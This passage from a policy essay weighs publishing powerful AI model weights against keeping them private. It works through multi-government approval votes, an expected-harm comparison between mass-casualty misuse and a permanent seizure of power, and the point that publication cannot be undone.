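A multinational developer could require several governments to approve sensitive uses of its strongest model. Suppose there are five governments, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of supporting an abusive use and a 90 percent chance of supporting a legitimate one. Requiring three votes would let through less than 1 percent of abusive uses and 99 percent of legitimate ones. Requiring unanimity would block almost all abuse but let through only 59 percent of legitimate uses. However, allied governments don't vote independently,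 and all five might support a use that harms a country outside the group.

These arrangements lose most of their control over an ability once someone publishes a model that has it. They could still give defenders and overseers a head start of several months.

### What the two camps would have to agree on

Suppose that publishing a model raises the chance of mass-casualty misuse by *m* and lowers the chance of a permanent seizure of power by *s*. If a seizure would be *k* times as bad as the misuse, publication reduces expected harm when *ks* is greater than *m*. If *m* is 1 percentage point and *s* is 0.2 percentage points, a seizure would have to be more than five times as bad for publication to reduce expected harm. If *s* is 2 percentage points, a seizure would only have to be more than half as bad.

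Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate from, so estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. The two camps could at least agree on what evidence should change their minds. For misuse, this could include safety tests and investigations of real attacks. For abuse of power, it could include whether companies let outsiders check how they use their own unreleased models, and whether governments punish developers for refusing requests. The risk of abuse of power is easy to underestimate because there is much less systematic evidence about it.

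A developer can publish a private model later but cannot withdraw weights it has already published. This favours waiting when the danger is unclear, as long as voters, courts or competitors can still make the developer share the model. If the developer's lead grew large enough for it to resist that pressure, others could no longer reverse the decision to keep the model private.

The disasters also differ in whether societies could recover from them. Societies can recover from most cyberattacks and have recovered from terrible pandemics, though the deaths were permanent. A government with obedient AI soldiers and police might never lose to a revolt, but a sufficiently lethal pathogen could also do permanent damage. The two camps would therefore have to decide whether the worst plausible misuse is survivable, and how large a private lead can become before nobody can reverse it.
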